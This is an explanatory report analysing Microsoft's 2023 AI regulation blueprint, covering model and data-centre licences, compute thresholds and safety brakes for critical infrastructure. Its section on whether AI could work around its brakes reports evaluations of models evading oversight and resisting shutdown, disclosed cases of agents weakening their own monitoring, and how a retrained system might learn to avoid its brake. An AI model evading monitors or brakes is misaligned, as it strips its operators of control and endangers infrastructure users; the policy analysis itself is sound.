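# Microsoft's 2023 blueprint for AI regulation: licensing, safety brakes and what followed

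## The blueprint of May 2023 and the moment it appeared

Microsoft published the policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* on 25 May 2023. In it, the company asked governments, mainly the US government, to regulate artificial intelligence, including parts of its own business. It called for a new regulator, licences for the most powerful AI models and the data centres that run them, and compulsory "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wrote the foreword and presented the paper in Washington the same day.

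The paper deals mainly with foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on a broad body of data and other people can put to many uses. Before such models, engineers usually built a smaller model for each task, such as translation, from many labelled examples. A foundation model learns from billions of pages of text, and the same model can summarise a speech, search legal files or write computer code. The best known in May 2023 was GPT-4, made by the San Francisco company OpenAI. Microsoft called the few most advanced foundation models "highly capable" and wanted licences only for those.

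### Microsoft's stake

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021. On 23 January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a third, larger "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft. As part of the deal, Microsoft (2023) committed to spending more on specialised supercomputers for OpenAI's research.

One such machine already stood west of Des Moines, Iowa. Microsoft built it for OpenAI's exclusive use, and OpenAI's staff in California developed GPT-4 on it. In *Governing AI*, his speech launching the paper, Smith said GPT-4 "was really made in Iowa", next to cornfields. The machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training a model. When it opened in 2020, it was among the five most powerful supercomputers in the world.

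Microsoft also ran the finished model in its Azure cloud and sold other companies access to it through the Azure OpenAI Service. It was building AI into its Bing search engine and Office programs, and GeekWire reported that it was adding AI to Windows in the week of the launch. Smith himself raised the question of where Microsoft came into the scheme and answered, "we fit in at every layer."

### From GPT-4 to the launch

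Public attention to AI had grown quickly. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached 100 million monthly users in two months, according to the British edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI*. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Two days later Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts documents and summarises emails.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of four AI companies at the White House: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. President Biden stopped by and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Associated Press' *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*. The White House readout (2023) says they discussed openness about AI systems, ways to test their safety, and their security against attack. Officials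 called on the companies to follow existing government guidance, and the executives agreed that more safeguards were necessary, but the readout records no specific promise from any company beyond further talks. Microsoft presented its paper partly as a response to this meeting, which is why the paper includes pledges by Microsoft as well as proposals for governments.

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush record of the hearing that day. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer,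 asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether the country needed a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so."

Nine days later Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licences and for a regulator to issue them. There was a difference in timing, though. Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want the licence for what current models could do. He had in mind later systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Microsoft illustrated its "highly capable" class with GPT-4, a model already on sale. (Altman's own emphasis later changed. Before the Senate in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".)

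Smith's audience on 25 May included members of Congress, officials, labour leaders and civil society groups, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI*.

### Five points and three layers

The blueprint has five points:

1. Build on government AI safety frameworks that already exist.
2. Require safety brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
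3. Develop a legal framework that follows the structure of the technology.
4. Promote transparency, and give academics and nonprofits access to AI.
5. Form public-private partnerships that use AI against the social problems new technology brings.

The third point, which Smith called the most substantive part of the paper, bases regulation on the layers of the technology "stack", an idea that shapes much of the rest. Software engineers use "stack" to mean a set of technologies in which each layer depends on the one beneath. Microsoft's stack for foundation models has five layers. From bottom to top, they are the data centres, the software that speeds up training, the models themselves, the programming interfaces (APIs) through which other software sends a model requests and receives its answers, and the applications that people use. Microsoft proposed legal duties for three of the five layers,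 each falling on whoever controls that layer.

| Layer | Example in 2023 | Who carries the duty | Rule Microsoft proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | ChatGPT, Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot | The organisation that uses AI to serve people | Mostly existing law |
| Highly capable models | GPT-4 | The developer | Safety requirements and a licence |
| Infrastructure | The data centre in Iowa | The operator | A licence with security duties |

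For example, a bank that uses GPT-4 to help decide who gets a mortgage would be responsible for the decision under existing discrimination law. OpenAI would need a licence for the model if the regulator counted GPT-4 as highly capable, and Microsoft would need one for the data centre. Each company would have to meet its own duty regardless of the duties of the other two.

The blueprint combined the two opposing positions from the Senate hearing. Its approach to applications was close to IBM's, which was to regulate uses of AI and rely on existing agencies. For models and data centres, Microsoft sided with Altman in supporting licensing.

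### Why existing law would mostly do for applications

Microsoft argued for leaving AI applications largely to existing law because most law governs conduct, whatever tool a person uses. American law forbids banks to discriminate by race when granting mortgages, even if they rely on software. Smith could not imagine a lawyer doing well in court with the plea that "a machine made us do it".

The same model may draft a party invitation or screen loan applicants, so the harm it can do depends on the setting. Microsoft argued that in many cases one can identify and test for that harm only once the application exists. A regulator who examined only the model would miss it, while a banking or aviation regulator already knows the setting.

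Microsoft acknowledged that this would give existing agencies much more work. The Food and Drug Administration would need specialists who can evaluate the use of AI in clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration would need specialists who can evaluate its use in aircraft design. Courts would have to learn how to examine an AI system's part in a decision. Microsoft promised to advise customers on using AI lawfully and to support training for legislators, judges and lawyers.

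At the hearing, Senator Chris Coons replied to Montgomery that existing regulators were short of resources and also lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Microsoft asked for funding, staff and expertise for regulators, which addresses the first problem but does little for the second. Its argument is strong where a statute already forbids the harm, as with mortgage discrimination, but without such a statute even better-trained officials have nothing to enforce. Microsoft itself found gaps of this kind, and wanted new laws to require labels on AI-generated video and audio in important cases, as well as new laws for AI in critical infrastructure. It claimed that no new law was necessary "in many areas", and chose its examples from the areas where that is easiest to show.

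Microsoft made the opposite argument for the two lower layers. It wrote that as developers made models larger, the models showed abilities that nobody had predicted and that smaller models had not shown. The company had sometimes discovered a model's limits only after a controlled release to users. No existing agency was responsible for examining such a model before release, and Microsoft did not think society should rely on the "good judgment and self-restraint" of developers.

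### Procurement under the NIST framework

The first of the five points needed no new law. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, had published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on how organisations should govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. Congress had ordered the work in 2020, and Microsoft was among the companies that took part in it. Microsoft now pledged to apply the framework to all its AI services and to do so over the summer.

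It also suggested a way to make other companies follow. The president would issue an executive order on federal purchasing, and the Office of Management and Budget would tell agencies to buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from suppliers that attested to meeting a minimum standard under the framework. Critical decision systems are those that can meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. A new programme office at NIST could set the minimum and help agencies apply it. Federal agencies might also have to follow the framework when building their own AI.

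The proposal was attractive because it could take effect quickly. The federal government buys a great deal of software and can impose conditions on its suppliers without a vote in Congress. Smith also hoped for a wider effect. He recalled that the first European data protection directive, in the 1990s, had helped create the profession of privacy lawyer, and he thought the NIST framework could do the same for responsible AI. The proposal was a modest safeguard, because suppliers would vouch for themselves, as federal suppliers already did on cybersecurity, and Microsoft described no outside check. Altman had asked for independent audits, although for the most powerful models rather than for government suppliers in general.

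### Transparency, research access and Microsoft's pledges

Under the fourth point, Microsoft supported a national registry of high-risk AI systems, open to the public. Each entry would explain in plain language where and why an organisation was using a system and what measures it had taken to protect safety and rights. Microsoft cited Amsterdam's existing register of the city's own algorithms as a model.

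The company also backed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing power and data for American academics. A federal task force had published the plan in January 2023. Training large models had become too expensive for most universities, and Microsoft argued that the public needed academics who could study commercial models independently. It wanted to open the pool to researchers in allied countries, and Smith pointed out that allies could then share the cost. Microsoft would also expand its own programmes, which gave academics access to its models and OpenAI's through an API. Researchers can use an API to send a model questions and study the answers, but they cannot inspect its internal parameters, which, as Microsoft noted, many experts thought developers should keep secret for security.

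Two of Microsoft's pledges about its own conduct are specific enough for outsiders to check. The first was that qualified experts independent of the product team would "red team" any high-risk system before its release, deliberately attacking it to find its faults. The company took the practice from financial services. These experts could be Microsoft's own employees, as long as they were not on the team that built the product. The second was an annual public report on how the company manages AI risks, covering its policies, systems, progress and performance. Microsoft did not commit to including any particular measurements.

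The fifth point is the least definite. Microsoft's examples were the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies after a gunman livestreamed his 2019 attack on two New Zealand mosques, and the help technology companies gave Ukraine against Russian cyberattacks. The company said deceptive AI-generated video called for similar cooperation.

### Early ideas and later editions

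Microsoft described its licensing proposals as "early ideas" and wrote that every part of the blueprint would benefit from wider discussion. The paper presents many proposals as "worth considering" or as one possible approach, and it contains no draft legislation. It is good evidence of the direction in which Microsoft wanted the law to move in May 2023, but much weaker evidence of the exact rules the company would have accepted.

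Editions for particular countries and regions soon followed. A European one accompanied a speech by Smith in Brussels on 29 June. The Indian edition came out on 23 August with a foreword that the company also published separately, as Smith (2023), in *India's AI Opportunity*. An undated Japanese edition refers to events of September 2023 and to an upcoming conference that October.

The Indian and Japanese editions of Microsoft's *Governing AI* keep all five points, including the safety brakes, but make the first less specific to the United States. In the Indian edition, governments could write either the NIST framework or "other relevant international standards" into their purchasing rules. Both editions also call for a multilateral framework under which an AI system certified as safe in one country could qualify as safe in another. Both compare this to aviation, where common standards let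 an airliner fly between countries without a refit. In the Japanese edition, Microsoft looked to the Hiroshima AI Process, the Japan-led G7 talks on AI, to advance such a framework.

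## Licences for powerful models and the data centres that run them

Microsoft meant its two licences to work together, so a highly capable model could run only in a licensed data centre. The data-centre licence would carry its own security duties, but Microsoft also wanted it because the company doubted that a regulator could enforce the model licence without it.

### Which models would count

The regulator would first have to decide which models counted as highly capable. Microsoft wanted it to exempt the "rich ecosystem" of existing models, and considered two ways to identify the few that would need a licence.

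One was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can calculate it from the size of the model and its training data. Microsoft called compute a "tractable proxy" for capability but did not expect it to remain one, because better algorithms, and possibly an entirely new architecture, would let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

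The other possible threshold was capability. The regulator would define abilities that matter to safety and security, or breakthroughs that people need to understand before going further, and any model with those abilities would need a licence. Microsoft did not list any, but *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gave examples that would fit, including automated cyberattacks and help for non-experts in designing biological weapons. Microsoft expected a capability threshold to be more durable but "unquestionably more complex", because researchers still had to work out what to measure. It suggested starting with compute and moving to capability "in short order".

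*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports Microsoft's view that compute is fairly easy to measure but further removed from risk than capability is. But Microsoft did not discuss a drawback of capability, which is that developers can test for it only once there is a model, whereas they know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. Microsoft also wanted advance notice of large training runs, which requires a measure available beforehand. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for government approval of frontier models, describes compute as the most effective filter available before training. A workable regime would probably have kept a compute threshold for the notice, even after capability tests had replaced it for the other rules.

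In the voluntary commitments it published in July, Microsoft (2023) made setting the licensing threshold an early task for whoever ran the regime. It had already offered governments its "specialized knowledge" to help set the threshold, so Microsoft would advise on who needed a licence while expecting to need licences itself.

### Two models and a line at 10²⁶

Microsoft set no number for the compute threshold, but a calculation shows how one would work. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is:

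training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The factor of 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to predict the next token and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters. The European Commission (2025) included a method based on a model's architecture in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. In one of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula gives the same result.

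Take two imaginary models and a line at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure the US government chose for a reporting rule in October 2023.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Licence needed |
| Smaller model | 500 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No licence needed |

Microsoft's own example of a "highly capable" model, GPT-4, would not have needed a licence under this threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵, the level in the EU's AI Act, would probably have covered GPT-4 and certainly both models in the table.

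Outsiders cannot always tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, so a regulator would need the developer's own records. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it marks the figure as speculative and thinks the true value probably lies between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

Gains in training efficiency also weaken any fixed compute threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.83 a year. At that rate, a developer could match the larger model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after little more than two months. It would need about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a year, slightly less than the smaller model used, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ after two years. Estimates vary widely, though. *The Closing Window* (Barnett,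 2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and at the top of that range the figure would fall to 2 × 10²⁴ after one year.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that growing compute budgets explain much of the measured progress. If so, developers who train at a modest scale would gain less than the yearly figure implies, and the threshold would erode more slowly.

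Barnett concludes that a regulator must lower the compute threshold when developers can train dangerous models beneath it. But a forecast by Epoch AI suggests that so many models will cross a fixed threshold that regulators must either cope with the numbers or raise it. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability has to lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to produce, while a regulator who wants to license only the few most advanced models has to raise it as developers use more compute. Microsoft wanted to cover abilities that matter to safety and also to confine the regime to a small number of models. No single threshold can do both for long, which is a good reason to use capability tests as well.

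### The model licence, step by step

Microsoft gave the regime three goals: to ensure that highly capable models were developed and deployed safely and securely, to keep information moving between licensees and their regulator so that they could act in time on important developments, and to provide a basis for cooperation between countries with shared aims. Microsoft wanted this cooperation because moving a model across a border was "currently trivial". A model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, are computer files. According to Barnett, those of the top open-weight models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

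The licence conditions mostly serve the first two goals. They would apply to the larger model in the table from before its training until after its release.

Microsoft proposed that the developer give the regulator "advance notification" of a training run, which is weaker than asking permission, and did not say how far in advance. It is also unclear whether the developer would need a model licence before training. The paper's text refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, but in its chart of the regime, safety and security requirements apply before release and the model licence covers only deployment. If the chart is right, the developer could train the model after giving notice, but would bear the cost of the run if the regulator then refused a licence.

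The developer would also carry out a comprehensive risk assessment to look for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities. Microsoft did not say when this would happen, but its promises about its own models suggest it would start early. In July 2023 Microsoft said that before training any highly capable model, it would write a safety plan setting out the safeguards for the whole training process.

A training run of this size can take weeks or months, and the model's abilities change during training. Microsoft therefore wanted "multiple checkpoints". The May paper lists these separately from testing. In the July version, the tests take place at the checkpoints, so experts would examine the partly trained model as well as the finished one. Microsoft did not say what would happen if the model failed a test.

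Internal and external experts would test the model extensively before release. This goes further than Microsoft's May pledge on red teaming, which its own employees could fulfil. In July the company partly closed the gap by promising that at least one outside expert would test any new highly capable model it trained itself. For OpenAI's models, it would refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI made available.

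The terms of release would depend on the risk the tests had found and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the risk that remained. A model might therefore be acceptable for one group of users but not for another. If the larger model proved very good at finding unknown flaws in common software, for example, security firms might get it first, and the public only after those firms had repaired the worst flaws. Microsoft's chart refers to deployment "for permitted uses", which suggests that a licence could contain limits of this kind. Microsoft did not say who would make the judgment, although a licence implies that the regulator would make the final decision.

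After release, the developer would have to keep checking that the safeguards worked and that people remained in control of the model. In the launch speech Microsoft published, Smith added a duty to tell the government about problems. He also said that the most powerful models must run in a "safe place", meaning a licensed data centre.

### The data-centre licence

Microsoft compared the data-centre licence with the rules for telecommunications networks and critical infrastructure. An operator would have to show technical competence in four areas:

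- cybersecurity, to keep attackers away from the model
- physical security at the site
- safety architecture, which includes the means to act as a second brake on AI that runs critical infrastructure
- potentially, compliance with export controls

The last of these concerned a gap in US law. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Egan and Heim pointed out that a Chinese organisation could still rent the same chips through the cloud. The data centre's operator is well placed to notice such rentals. Smith wanted a "new generation of export controls" that would also guard against the theft of models.

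Once licensed, the operator would have a continuing duty to protect the models on its machines and to exchange threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator. Microsoft did not want to reserve the work for large cloud companies, so a developer could choose among several licensed operators, or build its own data centre and apply for a licence.

Operators would also help the regulator find unlicensed developers. As "one possible approach", Microsoft suggested that operators report substantial uses of compute that looked like large training runs, so that the regulator could investigate. They could do this without knowing anything about the model. PPC Land reports that in another of the Commission's examples, a run of 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s came to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same rate per chip, the larger model would need about 68 million chip-hours, or about 100,000 chips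 working for four weeks.

Egan and Heim credited Microsoft with proposing the idea and worked it out in more detail. They noted that compute providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations. Their plan included a threshold that the government would reassess periodically, and rules on keeping records and detecting fraud. Providers would report customers who matched risk profiles set by the government. They also saw a practical advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after export.

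Egan and Heim also foresaw that a developer might evade the rules by dividing the larger model's training run equally among ten providers, each of which would see only 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They wanted providers to work together to counter this. Barnett considers training across many small sites one of the main ways to get around a compute limit, if the technique improves enough. Microsoft's proposal does not address this. It is also weaker where the developer owns the data centre, because the company would then have to report itself.

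Microsoft was inconsistent about which data centres needed a licence. The paper's chart requires one "for training and deployment" of powerful models, while the body requires one for data centres used for "testing or deployment". Read literally, the body exempts a site that a developer uses only for training, even though an operator would see the large runs that Microsoft wanted reported at such a site. Microsoft probably meant to include training, since elsewhere in the paper, and again in July, it refers to data centres on which models are "developed and deployed". It kept the inconsistency in the Japanese edition that autumn.

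The difference matters because far more places can run a model than can train one. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few GPUs can run a copy. A regulator could monitor the few sites able to train such a model, but would have much more trouble finding every site able to run a stolen copy.

Microsoft continued to support security rules for infrastructure after 2023. *Microsoft suggests Commerce Dept. adopt mandatory cybersecurity controls for AI chip providers* (Weber, 2024) reports that the company recommended cybersecurity requirements for all infrastructure providers that support AI, and that it opposed a blanket ban on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips.

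### Know your cloud, your customer and your content

Under the "know your customer" (KYC) rule, banks must verify who their clients are, assess the risk each one poses and watch their transactions for suspicious activity. Microsoft extended this rule to AI under the name KY3C.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires | Owed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know your cloud | The developer of a highly capable model | Using only licensed data centres | In effect, the regulator |
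| Know your customer | The company that deals directly with the customer, or the cloud operator | Knowing who has access to the model, at least for sensitive uses | In effect, the regulator |
| Know your content | The organisation that deploys the AI system | Labelling images, video or audio that AI has made or altered | The public |

The developer of a powerful model would have to run it in a licensed data centre. Smith (2023) explained in his written testimony to the Senate that September, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, that attackers might otherwise exploit weaknesses in a data centre to corrupt the model. The data-centre operator would have to prove to the regulator that it had taken the necessary precautions.

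Microsoft was less sure who should know the customer. In the foreword to the blueprint, Smith gave the duty to whichever company dealt directly with the customer, whether the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. A later passage gives it to the cloud operator in certain cases, and Microsoft conceded there that who should collect and keep the data needed more thought. If an engineering firm buys an application from a software company, and the application sends requests to a larger model in a third company's data centre, the software company would check the firm under the first version, while the data-centre operator would do so under the second, though it may never have dealt with the firm. In his testimony, Smith started with the cloud operator and said that developers and the operators of highly sensitive applications might also need to make checks.

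Smith pointed out that leading cloud companies already ran similar checks, using software to hunt for attackers, close their accounts and assess new accounts for signs of fraud. He also acknowledged that lawmakers would have to balance the checks against privacy and freedom of expression.

The content duty differs in that it gives information to the public. Smith suggested that it apply at least where there was a significant risk of harm. Deployers could use watermarks or provenance data, meaning information attached to a file about where it came from. Microsoft promised to mark images from its Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator products in this way. Labelling has little to do with the licence, however, because a fairly small image generator can produce a convincing fake and would fall far below any threshold meant for the most advanced models.

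### What the text leaves open

Microsoft's proposal left legislators to work out many of the rules, including the form and powers of the regulator. Microsoft wanted a new agency but did not say whether it should be an independent commission or part of an existing department. Nor did it say whether the agency could inspect a laboratory, stop a training run or withdraw a licence. Altman, in the testimony that Microsoft endorsed, had asked for an agency that could withdraw licences. By September Smith was supporting an outline for legislation by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which addressed some of these questions by proposing an independent oversight body that could conduct audits.

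Microsoft's blueprint sets no time limit for licensing decisions. In his launch speech, Smith said that licensing should "move forward quickly" to avoid slowing innovation, but he named no deadline either. If the regulator took eight months to decide on the larger model, a competitor could by then match that model with half the compute, at the rate of progress described earlier. The blueprint also provides no appeal for a developer whose application fails, and no way for anyone else to challenge a licence.

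Microsoft also did not specify penalties for a developer who trained a model without giving notice, or for an operator who failed to report a large run. It had justified the regime partly by the existence of actors who were not "well-intentioned". A licence without penalties would do little to restrain them, though honest companies might comply anyway.

It is unclear whether models already in use would have needed a licence. Microsoft said that it did not want to regulate the models that existed "today", which suggests an exemption, but GPT-4, its own example of the kind of model to be licensed, already existed. Legislators could have exempted existing models or given their owners time to apply, and Microsoft expressed no preference.

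Microsoft was also less definite about the licence in at least one country. In the original blueprint, it called for "new regulations and licensing" for highly capable models. In the same passage of the British edition, it asked only for "new regulations", although the chart still shows a licence.

Open-weight models are the most difficult gap. If the developer of the larger model published its weights, anyone could download and run it on their own machines. Nobody could then keep it inside licensed data centres, identify all its users or monitor what they did with it. Strictly applied, the conditions would forbid the open release of any highly capable model, but an exception would remove much of the licence's intended protection. The blueprint mentions open-source models only briefly, as important new arrivals that could not meet all the needs of academic research. In September Smith told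 the Senate that the effect of licensing on them needed deep consideration, and that the country should continue to foster open-source innovation. Crampton (2024), Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, later advised the US government to treat "open source" and availability as separate concepts. That distinction is useful because the conditions fail once people can obtain the weights, whatever the terms of the software licence, but it does not settle whether a developer could lawfully release the weights of a highly capable model.

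## Safety brakes for AI that runs critical infrastructure

A safety brake is a built-in way to detect unintended behaviour in an AI system and to disengage the system or shut it down. Microsoft wanted one brake in the AI system that controlled the critical infrastructure and a second, as a backup, in licensed data centres.

Whether a system needed a brake would depend mainly on its use. A small model that controlled the valves of a city's water supply might need one, even though it would fall far below any compute threshold for a licence.

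### The four steps

Microsoft proposed that governments take four steps:

1. Define the class of high-risk AI systems that need safety brakes.
2. Require developers to build the brakes in by design.
3. Ensure that operators test and monitor the systems.
4. Allow the systems to run only in licensed data centres, where people would have a second way to intervene.

In the United States, the Secretary of Homeland Security already identifies critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department, lists 16 sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services. Microsoft did not want brakes on all the AI in those sectors, and gave employee productivity tools and customer service agents as examples of low-risk systems. As a starting point for discussion, it suggested that the class cover AI systems that:

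- take decisions or actions affecting large networked systems
- process or direct physical inputs and outputs
- operate autonomously or semi-autonomously
- pose a significant risk of large-scale harm, whether physical, economic or environmental

Microsoft joined the criteria with "and", so a system would presumably have to meet all four. The table applies them to four systems that an electricity company might use. The generator example comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that CISA wrote with other US agencies and agencies from six allied countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes.

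| What the AI does | Affects a large network | Physical inputs or outputs | Acts on its own | Risk of large-scale harm | Brake needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the output of a region's power stations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends that output to engineers, who decide | Arguably | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Unclear |
| Predicts when a generator will fail | No | Yes | No | No | No |
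| Answers customers' questions about bills | No | No | Partly | No | No |

An AI that recommends power station output to engineers is harder to classify. The engineers formally control the stations, but after approving hundreds of good recommendations they may stop checking them, and the AI would then control the grid in practice. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can miss what it misses and lose the skill to work without it. The word "semi-autonomously" might cover this case, but the government would have to decide.

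Microsoft was inconsistent about who should build the brakes. In the foreword, Smith gives the job to the operators of the systems, while the body of the paper gives it to the developers. An effective brake would probably need work from both, because a water company that buys its control software may be unable to add a brake to it, and the developer may not know which actions are dangerous at a particular waterworks.

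For the third step, Microsoft again wanted tests of each component and the whole system in the setting where the operator planned to use the AI. CISA describes how operators can do this in stages, starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to a more realistic copy that includes real hardware, and only then trying the AI in the working plant.

Microsoft also wrote that it should be "provable" that people could remain in control at all times. This is a very high standard, because a successful test shows only that the brake worked in the situations the testers tried, and an AI system may meet others. CISA says that people often cannot tell why a model reached a decision, and considers it an open question whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial plants.

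In the fourth step, Microsoft assumes that the AI runs in a data centre, but according to CISA, some modern industrial controllers run small AI models themselves, next to the machines. Moving such a model to a distant data centre would delay its commands and give attackers another connection to exploit. CISA therefore advises operators to ask whether a product can work on site without constant internet access. Microsoft's proposal partly allows for this, since an infrastructure operator could build its own facility and apply for a licence. But Microsoft did not say whether a controller in a substation would count as a facility that needs a licence.

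### The elevator comparison

Microsoft took the idea of a safety brake from the elevator. In the 1850s, people thought Elisha Otis's elevators too dangerous to ride. At the World's Fair in New York in 1854, he stood on a platform above a crowd and had the cable cut, and the brake caught the platform at once. Microsoft argued that the brake reassured the public and so made tall buildings, and the modern city, possible. It also cited circuit breakers and the emergency brakes on trains and school buses as examples of societies accepting a dangerous technology once engineers had made it safer.

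The comparison supports the modest claim that a legal duty to fit safety equipment can help a new technology spread. It offers less evidence about whether engineers can build such equipment for AI. Otis had to guard against one obvious fault, a broken cable, and his brake was triggered by the loss of tension when the cable broke. An AI system can go wrong while all its parts work normally, so the designers of its brake must first define what counts as unintended behaviour.

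An elevator also falls the same way whether or not it has a brake, so an engineer can test the brake many times and expect the same result next year. Developers may retrain an AI system after installing its brake, and if they reward it for keeping a plant running without interruption, it may learn, even without any hostile purpose, to behave in ways that do not trigger the brake. The brake might then fail on the new version even if it passed every test on the old one.

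Finally, much critical infrastructure is dangerous when it stops, unlike an elevator, whose passengers may have to wait for help but will not fall.

### A brake on an electricity grid

Suppose an electricity company uses AI to balance a regional grid. At every moment, power stations and batteries must supply almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If they supply too little, the frequency of the current falls, and if it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects customers or generators to prevent damage. Every few seconds, the AI uses the frequency, the load on each line and the weather forecast to set the output of the power stations and batteries.

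The simplest brake would compare each command with fixed limits and block any that would overload a line. It would miss a series of commands that were each within the limits but together left the region without reserves. CISA recommends that operators define what safe behaviour looks like for the whole plant and check the AI against other sensors. As they gain experience, they can replace some fixed limits with software that detects unusual patterns. The brake would also have to detect a gradual decline in the AI's performance. For example, if the company trained the AI before the region built many solar farms, the AI's forecasts might become a little worse each month.

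A sensitive brake will also stop the AI by mistake. A brake that checks the AI once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If one check in 100,000 gave a false alarm, it would stop a healthy system about five times a year. If the AI also went wrong once a year and the brake caught it, about five of every six stops would be mistakes. CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with real faults in this way, and warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract staff.

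These mistakes matter because stopping the AI can cause a blackout. Suppose customers are using 10,000 megawatts and the AI has ordered batteries to supply 600 of them. If the batteries switch off when the AI does, the grid loses 6% of its supply at once. If they keep following their last order, nothing happens at first, but supply falls short as people come home and turn on their lights. In both cases something else has to take over quickly.

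CISA therefore recommends failsafe mechanisms that return any process run with AI to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch, and add possible AI failures to their emergency plans. On the grid, the company could keep its older control software running alongside the AI, ready to take over the batteries within seconds. Its engineers would need regular practice, since people who rarely run a grid by hand may be unable to do it in an emergency. Microsoft called its brakes "fail-safe systems" and mentioned resilience, but none of its four steps requires a fallback.

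It also matters who can disengage the AI. The engineers in the control room are the natural choice, because they know how much reserve the grid has and could disconnect the AI from one group of batteries while it keeps controlling the rest. But CISA warns that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The brake would therefore have to stop the fastest faults automatically. Microsoft expected the system's operator, the data centre and the regulator to coordinate closely, but did not say which of them could order a shutdown or who would decide if they disagreed.

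The data centre's brake would help if an attack or a software fault had disabled the brake in the grid application. The data centre's staff could stop the program or cut its connection to the grid. But they could not see whether the grid was ready to run without the AI, and stopping the program would not reverse the commands it had already sent. The electricity company's own equipment would have to switch to the fallback whenever commands stopped arriving. The data centre's brake would be less independent if the company ran its own licensed data centre, since the same management could make the same mistake with both brakes.

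### Could the AI work around its brakes?

Microsoft itself raised the objection that if AI becomes more capable than people, it might override the brakes or avoid them by predicting how people will respond.

In reply, Microsoft cited tests of the best models then available. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. Microsoft reported that neither model was capable enough to do these things.

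However, the tests covered existing systems, while the objection was about future ones. Microsoft partly accepted this. It limited the finding to "today", supported the center's call for further research, and argued for regulating highly capable models in order to "get ahead of the future". By 2026 developers had disclosed cases of AI agents weakening their own monitoring, so the 2023 test results no longer give any assurance that AI won't interfere with its safety brakes.

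As a result, the rest of Microsoft's reply, that governments need to keep testing advanced models, has become more persuasive. Microsoft could also have mentioned the data centre's separate brake, since a brake outside the AI's reach is harder for it to defeat, whatever its abilities. CISA recommends a similar separation, in which operators send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network. This suits AI that only gives advice, but the AI that balances the grid has to send commands, so the company must leave at least one path open and guard it.

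### Later laws and official guidance

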